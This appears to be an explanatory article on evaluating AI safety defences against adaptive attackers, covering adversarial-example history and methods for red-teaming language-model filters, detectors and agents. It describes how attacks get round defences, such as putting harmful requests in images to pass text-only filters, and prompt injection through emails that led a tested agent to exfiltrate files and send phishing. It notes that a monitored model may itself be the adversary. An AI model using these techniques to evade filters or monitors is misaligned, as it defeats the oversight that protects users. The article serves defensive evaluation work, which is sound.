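# Testing AI safety techniques against attackers who adapt

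## What a robustness claim says, and what it means for an attacker to adapt

AI developers use many techniques to keep their models from helping people do harm and from misbehaving on their own. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, try to delete dangerous knowledge from it, put filters around it, or have a second model monitor what it does. Each of these techniques is a *defence*. A developer who presents a defence usually makes a robustness claim, which states that the defence will keep working when someone tries to defeat it. The developer usually supports this claim with a test in which people or programs play the attacker, and summarises the results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

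Robustness claims have a poor record. Researchers first saw many of them fail for defences of image classifiers, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in *The Attacker Moves Second* with twelve defences for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In many of these cases, the developers had tested their defence with attacks that weren't designed for it.

### Averages and worst cases

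An ordinary test of a machine-learning model measures its average error rate on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs drawn from the kind of data it will handle. The rate is trustworthy because the inputs are chosen without regard to which ones the model gets wrong. An attacker looks for the inputs it gets wrong, so what matters is the worst input the attacker can reach, however rare it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates how little random testing reveals about such inputs. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a tester who tries a million has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a single failure. An attacker who searches for a failure may find one and can then use it repeatedly.

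In symbols, the two quantities are

$$\text{average risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),y)\big], \qquad \text{worst-case risk} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

where *f* is the model, *x* an input, *y* the right answer, *L* a measure of how wrong the output is, and Δ the set of changes that the attacker may make to the input. The worst-case risk is still an average over inputs, but the attacker has first spoiled each input as badly as the rules permit.

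Testers can rarely compute that maximum, so they run some attack and record the worst result it finds. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* that an attack that falls short of the maximum gives only a lower bound on the risk. A weak attack therefore makes the defence look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

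Detectors, programs that flag harmful inputs to a model, show how the two kinds of measurement can differ. Their developers often report AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random harmful input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. This is an average over a fixed collection of inputs. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tested its own detector against a published attack, using the threshold intended for deployment. The attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests against one language model and 94% against another, and the detector flagged none of them. A detector can have a high AUROC on a fixed collection and still miss inputs that an attacker has altered to score below its threshold.

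### Threat models, access and secrecy

No defence could survive an attacker with unlimited powers, who might overwrite the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers therefore need a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. An example of a complete claim, from Athalye and colleagues, is that an image classifier keeps 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access to it and may change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that makes larger changes may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

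Claims about chatbots rarely have such a neat limit, because a user can type anything. Their threat models instead have to specify which harmful outcomes count, what the attacker can see and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The main distinction in what an attacker can see is between white-box and black-box access. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and internal states, and can calculate how a small change to the input would alter the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Nasr and colleagues split black-box access further, according to whether the attacker also sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs or only the finished text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds a grey-box range for partial knowledge, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights. A defence that withstands every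 white-box attacker also withstands every black-box one, but a defence that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one. White-box access is normal for a model whose weights anyone can download. For a model that people reach only through a chat window, it is a deliberately severe assumption, which NIST justifies as a way to test against worst-case adversaries.

Kerckhoffs's principle, as it applies to AI, is that a defence must hold even when the attacker knows its design. Many developers would like to add the further limit that the attacker doesn't know how the defence works, but cryptographers stopped relying on that long ago. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not require secrecy and must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands, so that only the key has to stay secret. Shannon, in *Communication Theory of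 Secrecy Systems* (1949), assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defended the assumption as pessimistic and therefore safe, and as realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out how the system works. A company may still keep its filters private, as long as it tests them as though it had published them.

Carlini and colleagues still allow a defence to rely on a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. A single random vector that the defence adds to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. By the same reasoning, a hidden instruction at the start of a chatbot's conversation is a poor secret if users can get the model to recite it, even though it is easy to replace.

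### Static evaluation, adaptive attack and the cases in between

A static evaluation tests a defence with attacks that were fixed before the defence existed, or with generic attacks that the tester does not tailor to it. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then modifies the defence, the earlier attack no longer shows whether the defence is robust, and an adaptive attack has to take the modification into account. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final run on held-out test data in ordinary machine learning.

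A low success rate in a static evaluation is weak evidence of robustness because the attacks' inventors tuned them against earlier targets. Carlini and colleagues see a good chance that such attacks will work badly, or fail outright, on a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength. Developers of language model defences also often build known attack strings into the design, for instance as training examples. Nasr and colleagues warn that the small public collections of such strings increase the risk of overfitting, in which the defence learns little beyond the particular examples.

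In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), static attacks rarely succeeded against several defences, but up to 50% of adaptive attacks did. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, since the static rate covers 420 cases and the adaptive rate covers only 40, drawn from a subset that the researchers call vulnerable. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) gives clearer evidence that static tests can favour the weaker defence. It compares two ways of training a model to resist attack, called BCT and ACT. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT in the static tests, but an attacker trained separately for each target succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against ACT.

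Many published tests fall between the two definitions. The most common use a generic optimiser, a program that tries many variations of an input and keeps those that bring the attacker closer to the goal. An optimiser can look adaptive because it reacts to the target's responses, but if the tester runs it unchanged, the test counts as a static evaluation because nobody has adjusted the search to how the defence works. The attack on the detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* is a borderline case. It came from *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024), which customises its attacks for each model but not for each request. The attack took the model's tendency to refuse into account but ignored the detector's score, so it was adaptive towards the model but not the detector.

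The attack still succeeded. A successful generic attack shows that the defence has failed, whatever anyone calls the attack, but the tester learns little when one fails. The detector's developers rightly claimed only that it catches new unsafe inputs from people who are not adapting to it. Such a detector may still be useful against unsophisticated misuse, but Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to an attacker unaware of the defence as a bare minimum that in no way suggests resistance to later attacks.

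Researchers also often test a new defence by copying an attack that broke an earlier one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this often in papers that called their tests adaptive. An attack adapted to one defence becomes a fixed attack when it is used unchanged against another, and the quantity it was designed to maximise may no longer track success. The missing adaptation can be small. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recounts how Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack that the developers of the Circuit Breakers defence had used in their own evaluation. The modified attack succeeded 100% of the time on both released models.

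The hardest case to classify is an attack tuned to the defence but run on a tiny budget. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing power, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues accept a computational limit only if breaking the defence requires solving a problem as hard as those that protect ciphers, not if a cluster of processors could break it in a day.

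*AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for AI agents that use tools, handled this better than most. It gave an attacker who knew the defence 200 attempts at each of 61 test cases, and the attacker succeeded in four cases (6.56%) with one underlying model and six (9.84%) with another. It then repeated the test on the first model with 500 attempts per case, to check whether the limit on attempts explained the low success rate. Even 500 is modest. One widely used automated attack uses about a quarter of a million queries on a single short string of text, though queries in different methods are not necessarily equivalent. Results of this kind support a claim about attackers who give up after a few hundred tries. Whether that claim is enough for a developer depends on the threat model. A limit of 200 is realistic if the operator can reliably cut attackers off after 200 failures, but if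 the tester chose the number to save money, the attack meets only part of the definition.

### Defences that update themselves

Some researchers also call defences *adaptive*. Croce and colleagues studied nine image-classifier defences that adjust the input or the model for each image, and found that all nine were less robust than the original papers had reported. One reason is that the adjustment can stop standard attack programs from working properly, which makes a defence look stronger than it is.

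A newer version of the idea works over many encounters. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that an attacker learns from each failed attempt, while the typical defence retains nothing from the attacks it has blocked or missed. The paper measures the effect with two published attacks that revise their approach after each failure. A guard that had cut a fixed attack's success rate to nearly zero failed against these attacks in roughly one episode in three. The paper proposes a defence that learns from the attacks it meets.

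This kind of learning may well help a defence, but it does not make a test adaptive. The defence's update rule is part of its design, so under Kerckhoffs's principle we should assume the attacker knows it too. The attacker can then plan around the rule, perhaps by using the first attempts to mislead the defence about what an attack looks like. A complete specification of such a defence has to include the update rule and the defence's state at the start of the test.

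### The best attack for each input

A tester with several good attacks can still understate the danger by summarising the results badly. Suppose the tester runs each of three attacks, A, B and C, on the same ten inputs.

| Attack | Inputs on which it succeeds | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 30% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 30% |
| Best attack for each input | 1 to 9 | 90% |

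A report that gives the rate of the strongest single attack puts the danger at 30%. An attacker who uses A on the first three inputs, B on the next three and C on the three after that succeeds on nine of the ten. Write *s*(*a*, *x*) = 1 if attack *a* succeeds on input *x* and 0 if it fails, with *n* inputs and a set *A* of attacks. Then

$$\underbrace{\max_{a\in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} s(a,x)}_{\text{best average over attacks}\;=\;0.3} \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\ \max_{a\in A} s(a,x)}_{\text{average of the best attack per input}\;=\;0.9}$$

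The inequality always holds because, on every input, the best available attack does at least as well as any attack chosen in advance. The per-input rate also cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, and in the example it equals that sum because no two of the three attacks succeed on the same input. Athalye and colleagues recommend per-input reporting, which they express as accuracy. In the example, the defence's accuracy is 70% against the strongest single attack and 10% against the best attack for each input.

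The example is deliberately extreme. Carlini and colleagues observe that in practice the strongest single attack often gives a result very close to the per-input figure. They still prefer the per-input figure, partly because it avoids confusion when one defence looks better than another against one attack and worse against a different one.

A related experiment in *False Floors* (2026) shows that an attacker's success can depend on whether it may choose case by case. The experiment tested a pool of language models with prompt templates. A fixed template succeeded at a rate of 0.7027. An attacker who could choose a template, but had to use the same one for the entire pool, did no better, at 0.7018. An attacker who knew which model it faced and chose a template for each one succeeded more often. The formula has the attacker choose per input rather than per model, but the arithmetic is the same.

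The researchers also selected templates on one set of runs and scored them on another, a precaution worth copying. Language models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester who picks the best template and scores it on the same runs will count some luck as attacker success. The per-input rate describes an attacker who can try every attack on every input, or who can tell beforehand which one will work. If a single failure locks the attacker out, the real risk may be lower. In another respect, the rate always makes the defence look too strong, because the set *A* contains only the attacks the tester thought of.

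### The techniques under test

Nasr and colleagues note that the history of broken defences extends well beyond image classifiers and chatbots, to unlearning and defences against backdoors. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model, ideally as if the model had never trained on it. Backdoor removal is meant to rid a model of hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Jailbreak defences, such as refusal training and filters, are meant to stop users from getting help that the developer wants the model to refuse. Defences against prompt injection protect users from instructions that an outsider has hidden in data the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model away from the user's task. Companies that offer models to the public combine several such measures into layered safeguards and have people or programs attack them to find weaknesses,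 which is called red-teaming. In monitoring, a person or another model watches what a model does, writes or computes internally for signs of misbehaviour, so the adversary who knows the defence may be the model itself.

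## How the norms for testing defences were learned on image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". In 2013 two research groups, one including Battista Biggio and the other including Christian Szegedy, showed that a neural network can misclassify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

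An attacker who can see the classifier's weights usually finds such changes by following the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. A program changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, keeps the total change within the limit set by the threat model, and repeats. Researchers run these attacks on public image datasets, most commonly MNIST (70,000 handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object) and the more difficult ImageNet. They usually report accuracy under attack, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

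Because the images were public and the limit on the attacker was exact, outsiders could check a developer's claim under the developer's own conditions. In three studies published between 2017 and 2020, outsiders tested 32 defences this way and got past 30 of them, at least in part. The norms for testing defences come largely from working out why the original tests had missed the weaknesses.

### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

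By 2017 researchers had made little progress on getting classifiers to label adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers. The first did not know a detector was in place. The second knew everything about the detector, including its weights. The third knew how the developers had trained the detector but, without its weights, had to train a copy and develop an attack on it that might also work on the original.

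Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. The developers had mostly tested with weak attacks, some of which take a single step along the gradient. One detector, which reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images that simple attacks produced. Against a stronger attack that was still not designed to evade the detector, it caught 81% and flagged 28% of harmless images.

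An attacker who knew how each detector worked could evade all ten detectors. One defence for handwritten digits had caught 98.5% of adversarial examples made without taking it into account. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended model directly, they succeeded every time, and they had to alter the images only 10% more on average than for an undefended classifier.

Some detectors relied on peculiarities of a particular dataset. In MNIST, the pixels at the border of an image are nearly always black, and standard attacks happened to change them slightly. A detector that used this difference worked on MNIST until an attacker left the border pixels unchanged, and the difference did not exist in CIFAR-10.

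The most resistant detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off, and flagged images on which the answers varied. It still caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack. They worked out that the quantity they were optimising was badly suited to a gradient search, replaced it, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes to the images had to be about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them. If they had stopped after the first attempt, Carlini and Wagner would have reported that the detector was fairly robust.

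### Defences that hid the gradient

After 2017, more developers tested their defences with strong gradient-based attacks, and new defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. The defences' developers claimed, without mathematical proof, that all nine were robust against white-box attackers. Seven relied on gradient masking, which deprives the attacker of a useful gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial examples. Similarly, a hiker who finds the way down to a valley by feeling the slope underfoot would get no guidance on a flat terrace, even though the valley is still below.

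The seven defences masked their gradients in three ways. Some included an operation such as rounding, which has no usable gradient. Others added randomness, so a gradient computed on one run was a poor guide to the next. A few passed the image through so many steps of computation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. Athalye and colleagues replaced operations like rounding with smooth approximations when computing the gradient, averaged over the randomness, and rewrote the long computations in terms of other variables. They defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

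The original test results for thermometer encoding, a defence, contained evidence that the white-box attack used was failing. The classifier kept 80% accuracy under that attack, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different model. A white-box attacker can use those same examples, so a competent white-box attack should reduce accuracy at least as much. An attack tailored to the defence cut accuracy to 30%.

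Athalye and colleagues could not show that the other two defences were weaker than claimed. Both used adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training and its variants have held up since, though they lower accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that the newest robust models have narrowed the gap with undefended models in accuracy on these images, but that it is still substantial.

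### Thirteen defences with better tests

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that developers had tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. The table gives some of the results from 2018 and 2020.

| Defence | Study | Accuracy under the developers' attacks | Accuracy under the tailored attack |
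|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 2018 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 2020 | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | 2020 | 55% | 37% |

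The rows use different images and limits, so the table does not rank the defences. The falls in accuracy also mean different things. Mixup inference kept 43.9%, but the underlying model reached 42.5% without it, so the defence added almost nothing. Asymmetrical adversarial training still provided some robustness, though less than ordinary adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, so the sample is not random, but they did not drop any after seeing the results. "Nearly all" somewhat overstates how many of the papers tested adaptively, since Tramèr and colleagues report that three of the thirteen contained no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. The other ten did attempt adaptive tests and still overestimated their defences.

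Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the defences' developers had designed. The developers of one detector had combined four goals into a single quantity, which is very hard to optimise because progress on one can undo progress on another. Others had stopped their attacks too early. Against the ensemble diversity defence, running the standard attack with more and larger steps cut accuracy from 48% to 10%. Repeated runs and a second, quite different attack brought it to zero.

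### How k-Winners-Take-All fell

The case of k-Winners-Take-All shows how a developer can run many attacks and still miss a fatal weakness. A neural network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which hands a long list of numbers to the next. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) proposed keeping only the *k* largest numbers in each list and setting the others to zero. For a list *y* with entries *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, the rule is

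$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose *k* is 2 and a layer produces the numbers 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10. The rule keeps the first two and sets the others to 0. If a tiny change to the image swaps the two middle numbers, the rule passes on 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0. The second entry drops from 0.51 to 0, and such jumps occur in every layer. As an attacker gradually alters the image, the classifier's error therefore stays roughly level, jumps, and stays level again. The gradient describes only the level stretch around the current image. The developers wanted this effect because it stops an attacker from following the gradient.

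The developers of k-Winners-Take-All tested it with several standard white-box attacks, all of which depend on the gradient that the defence had made useless. According to Tramèr and colleagues, those attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps and without repeated attempts. The developers also ran a transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples for a separately trained copy and tries them on the real target. They regarded this as the strongest kind of black-box attack, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes the version they used as weak and not adaptive. Transfer attacks depend on a close match between the copy and the target, and even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a poor test of a claim of 50% accuracy. The developers reported that accuracy with adversarial training, and 13.1% without it.

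The developers had not tested attacks that query the defended model itself and use only its outputs. They had assumed that gradient-based attacks are always stronger than black-box attacks, but that advantage holds only when the gradient is informative.

Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard gradient-based attack for 400 steps. The error fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the error around individual images and found level stretches and sudden jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% to the input. This suggested that the attacker needed to measure the slope over a wider area. Their final attack averaged the gradient over thousands of random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps. Within the same limit on pixel changes that the developers had used, it cut accuracy to 0% for the model without adversarial training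 and to 0.16% for the model with it.

Adversarial training alone would have preserved close to half of the accuracy, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the benefit of that training. This is probably because adversarial training works only as well as the attack used to generate its examples. If masked gradients prevent that attack from finding strong examples, the classifier never learns to resist them.

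### Eight norms and the reasons for them

Carlini and Wagner ended their 2017 study with a short list of recommendations. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues expanded this kind of advice into a long checklist. They included each item because it would have revealed the flaw in several broken defences they knew of. Their guidelines and the later studies together support eight main norms.

1. State the threat model, and check that its limits make sense. The developers of one defence for handwritten digits claimed over 75% accuracy against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. Changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit, so at 55 the "right answer" is no longer well defined.

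2. Assume that the attacker knows the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. Carlini and Wagner included an unaware attacker in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even then. They later regretted not saying so, and asked other researchers not to cite their study in support of testing against such an attacker.

3. Design the attack after the defence is frozen. A developer who tests with the same attack used in training is likely to overestimate robustness, because the defence may have adapted to that attack alone. The developers of thermometer encoding trained and tested against the same weak attack, and this is how they arrived at 80%.

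4. Attack the whole system. The developers of the digit defence above made adversarial examples for the bare classifier and then checked whether their image-cleaning step removed them. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked the cleaning step and the classifier together, they needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as with no defence. A tester may still concentrate on the weakest component, provided that the final score comes from the complete system.

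5. Optimise a goal that really tracks success. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each category, and in one version an attacker has to fool only the detector for the category that the classifier chose. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of other detectors too, which wasted much of the permitted change. Correcting the goal was the main step in reducing that version's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

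6. Use several different methods, and count the worst case for each input. Methods that share a weakness will fail together. The developers of the ensemble diversity defence had used an impressive number of attacks, but three of them were nearly identical. A useful set includes at least one attack that does not rely on the gradient.

7. Check that the attack itself works. More steps or a looser limit should never make it less successful, and an attacker with no limit should always win. The developers of the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy when each pixel could change by 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than guess, which on ten categories means about 10%. The developers took the same graph as evidence that their defence did not depend on gradient masking.

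8. Release the code and the trained model, and invite others to attack them. Seven of the ten detectors from 2017 came without code, even after Carlini and Wagner asked for it. For the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as evaluating them. All thirteen developers in the 2020 study published their code or supplied it on request, and reading it exposed mistakes that the papers did not reveal. In one case the developers had left a standard operation out of their attack, and the same faulty routine was part of the defence.

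Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest known defences don't satisfy them all. Their first instruction is to keep thinking about the particular defence being tested. They also wanted more people to re-evaluate existing defences, since they counted only about one paper that did so for every ten that proposed new ones.

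### Testing the attack with a planted weakness

The checks in the seventh norm mostly look for signs that an attack has gone wrong. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a more direct check, in which the tester plants a weakness in a copy of the defence and sees whether the attack finds it. They compare a robustness claim to a theorem and the evaluation to its proof. A reader can reject a proof by pointing to a faulty line, without showing that the theorem is false. A tester should likewise be able to show that an evaluation is inadequate without breaking the defence.

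For each test image, the tester copies the defended network and replaces only its last layer. The new layer has to separate slightly altered versions of the image from versions altered by the full amount the threat model allows. The tester uses the copy only if it separates these examples perfectly, because then at least one permitted change is certain to flip its answer, and a competent attack should find one. The tester also tries random changes, because an attack's success is weak evidence that it works if random changes succeed as often.

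Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had also studied. To pass, an attack had to find the planted weakness at least 95% of the time, and eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed. Researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. No one had yet broken the other two, so they could be used to check whether the test predicts failures.

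For one of the defences, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers then discovered that part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. After they fixed this and ran the attack for longer, it found the planted weakness every time, and the real defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector, which its developers had tested with an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. A new attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

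The test can miss mistakes. The developers of one defence had a sound attack but gave it the wrong labels, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's errors. The test did not catch this because the classifier's labels are always right on the modified copy. In another case, the test missed a mistake because the planted weakness was too easy to find. An adequate attack can also fail the test. Four improved attacks scored below 95% but still broke the defences they targeted. All thirteen defences were weak, so the study provides little evidence about how the test behaves when a defence is robust. Passing the test is a minimum requirement for an attack, and testers have to redesign the test for systems that make decisions in a different way.

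### What standard attack suites added

Many evaluations failed for mundane reasons, such as too few steps or poorly chosen settings. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the developer doesn't make those choices, and it counts a defence as beaten on an image if any attack succeeds. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed dramatically on some classifiers, but at least one always worked well. In an example from Zimmermann and colleagues, one defence kept 32.32% accuracy against its developers' original attack, 8.16% against one of AutoAttack's components and 0.71% against another.

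A common procedure also let researchers compare defences. *RobustBench* (2020) set up a public leaderboard, which covered more than 120 defended models by 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known estimate, so a stronger attack can correct the AutoAttack figure. It was still the most widely used benchmark of its kind in 2026, according to *VanillaBench*.

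AutoAttack runs unchanged on every target, so it is a static evaluation, though a much stronger one than most developers had been using. Four of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also been tested with AutoAttack, which only partly succeeded on two of them. The tailored attacks broke both completely. AutoAttack also cannot be applied directly to many other designs, including detectors that reject suspicious images.

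Later suites lowered the scores further. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a program that uses its early successes against a model to choose where to start its next attempts, and skips images that seem too hard. It found lower accuracy than earlier methods on every one of nearly 50 defended models, using about a tenth as many steps on average. The older suites had therefore somewhat overstated the robustness of all these models. The program adjusts its search to each model, but it does not examine how the defence works or change the attack's objective.

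Tramèr and colleagues argue that a fixed suite of attacks cannot be enough, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. Developers who design their defences to score well on a known suite may build such defences without meaning to. In 2020 they concluded that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand. Their argument is strongest against a program whose methods are fixed in advance. It does not rule out an automated tester that reads a defence's code, works out why the usual attacks fail and writes a new attack.

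## How to plan, run and report an adaptive test

The norms researchers developed by testing image classifiers also apply to language models, but a tester of language models has more to decide. The tester must choose how to judge whether an answer is harmful, since people may disagree, and which attackers to use, since the strongest may be a person, a program or another model. The tester should write down these choices before the first attack, because some of them can shift the measured success rate by tens of percentage points.

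*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is a good example to follow through the steps. CAISI tested whether an attacker could use prompt injection to hijack an AI agent, a language model that uses tools such as email and file storage to carry out a user's tasks. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures describe an old model, but the test design is still sound.

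### Write the claim and the threat model

For an agent, a testable claim might be that an outsider who controls one email or file cannot make the agent perform any action on a given list.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) give a full threat model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Their attacker controls at least one source of untrusted text, knows the whole system including the defence, and can keep revising the attack. The attacker cannot change the model's weights or the program that enforces the rules. The threat model assumes that the user's own messages are trustworthy, though Narisetty and colleagues warn that this can be wrong, since an attacker may trick a user into pasting in hostile text.

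This much detail is necessary because an attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that this probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the tester samples, and the conditions under which the attacker works. If two tests differ in these respects, comparing their rates may be like comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

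The list of harmful goals deserves particular care. CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks that testers can combine with malicious ones. CAISI fixed bugs in the scenarios and added harms the set lacked, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying out a user's files in bulk and sending personalised phishing emails. The agent often complied with each of these three.

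### Freeze the defence and list what it relies on

The tester next holds constant every part of the defended system, including the model version, any hidden instructions, the filter thresholds and any rule the defence uses to update itself. Companies can change a hosted model without notice, so a tester without the weights should record dates and keep full transcripts.

Before freezing the defence, the developer should check that the system is still useful, since a model that refuses everything would pass any test of misuse. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) runs attack tests only on configurations that still handle ordinary requests satisfactorily.

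The tester then writes down what has to be true for each part of the defence to stop an attack. Some of these assumptions are easy to test once written down. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two text-only filters in front of a model that also accepts images. Such filters rely on harmful requests arriving as text. When they did, one filter blocked all 100 requests and the other blocked 81. When the researchers put the same words into images, neither filter blocked any, because the images never reached the filters. For the same reason, neither blocked any of 200 harmless requests in images. A third filter, which could read images, blocked 99 out of 100 harmful requests in each form.

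Other assumptions take more thought. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defence that places a rule-checker between an agent and its tools. The checker is an ordinary program, so persuasive text can't make it allow a forbidden action. But a language model writes the rules, and an attacker might be able to influence that model. Progent's developers targeted it in their own adaptive attacks. An attacker could also look for harmful actions that the rules permit.

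After picking the weakest assumption, the tester needs to choose an attack goal that matches it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tested several jailbreak defences that had originally faced only the attacks available at the time. The new attack, a harder test than any of the original ones, searched for natural-sounding text and optimised the quantity that each defence computes.

### Choose attackers with different strengths

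Nasr and colleagues describe most attacks on language models as the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate attacks, scores the system's responses, and uses the most promising candidates to propose better ones. Attackers differ mainly in who or what proposes the candidates.

Gradient methods, which need the model's weights, work reliably and with little compute on images. Text is harder because it consists of separate words, and a small change in wording can alter a model's response unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attackers that work directly with text. A developer who has the weights should probably still include a gradient attack, because it can find strings that no person would think to write.

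Search needs only the system's responses, so it also works on closed systems. In a common version, a language model writes variations on the attempts that have gone best so far. The resulting attacks are usually readable, which helps the developer understand what went wrong. The weak point is the score, because if the tester records only success or failure and every early attempt fails, the scores don't show which attempts came close. Nasr and colleagues therefore also used written feedback on the attempts to guide their search.

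Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model itself, making approaches that scored well more likely. The attacker can thus learn the peculiarities of one defence. Against Data Sentinel, a defence against prompt injection, Nasr and colleagues' attacker scored poorly at first because the defence stopped all its simple attempts. It then found a few that partly worked and improved rapidly. However, this method needs a large number of queries, and the attacker tends to exploit any flaw in the scoring.

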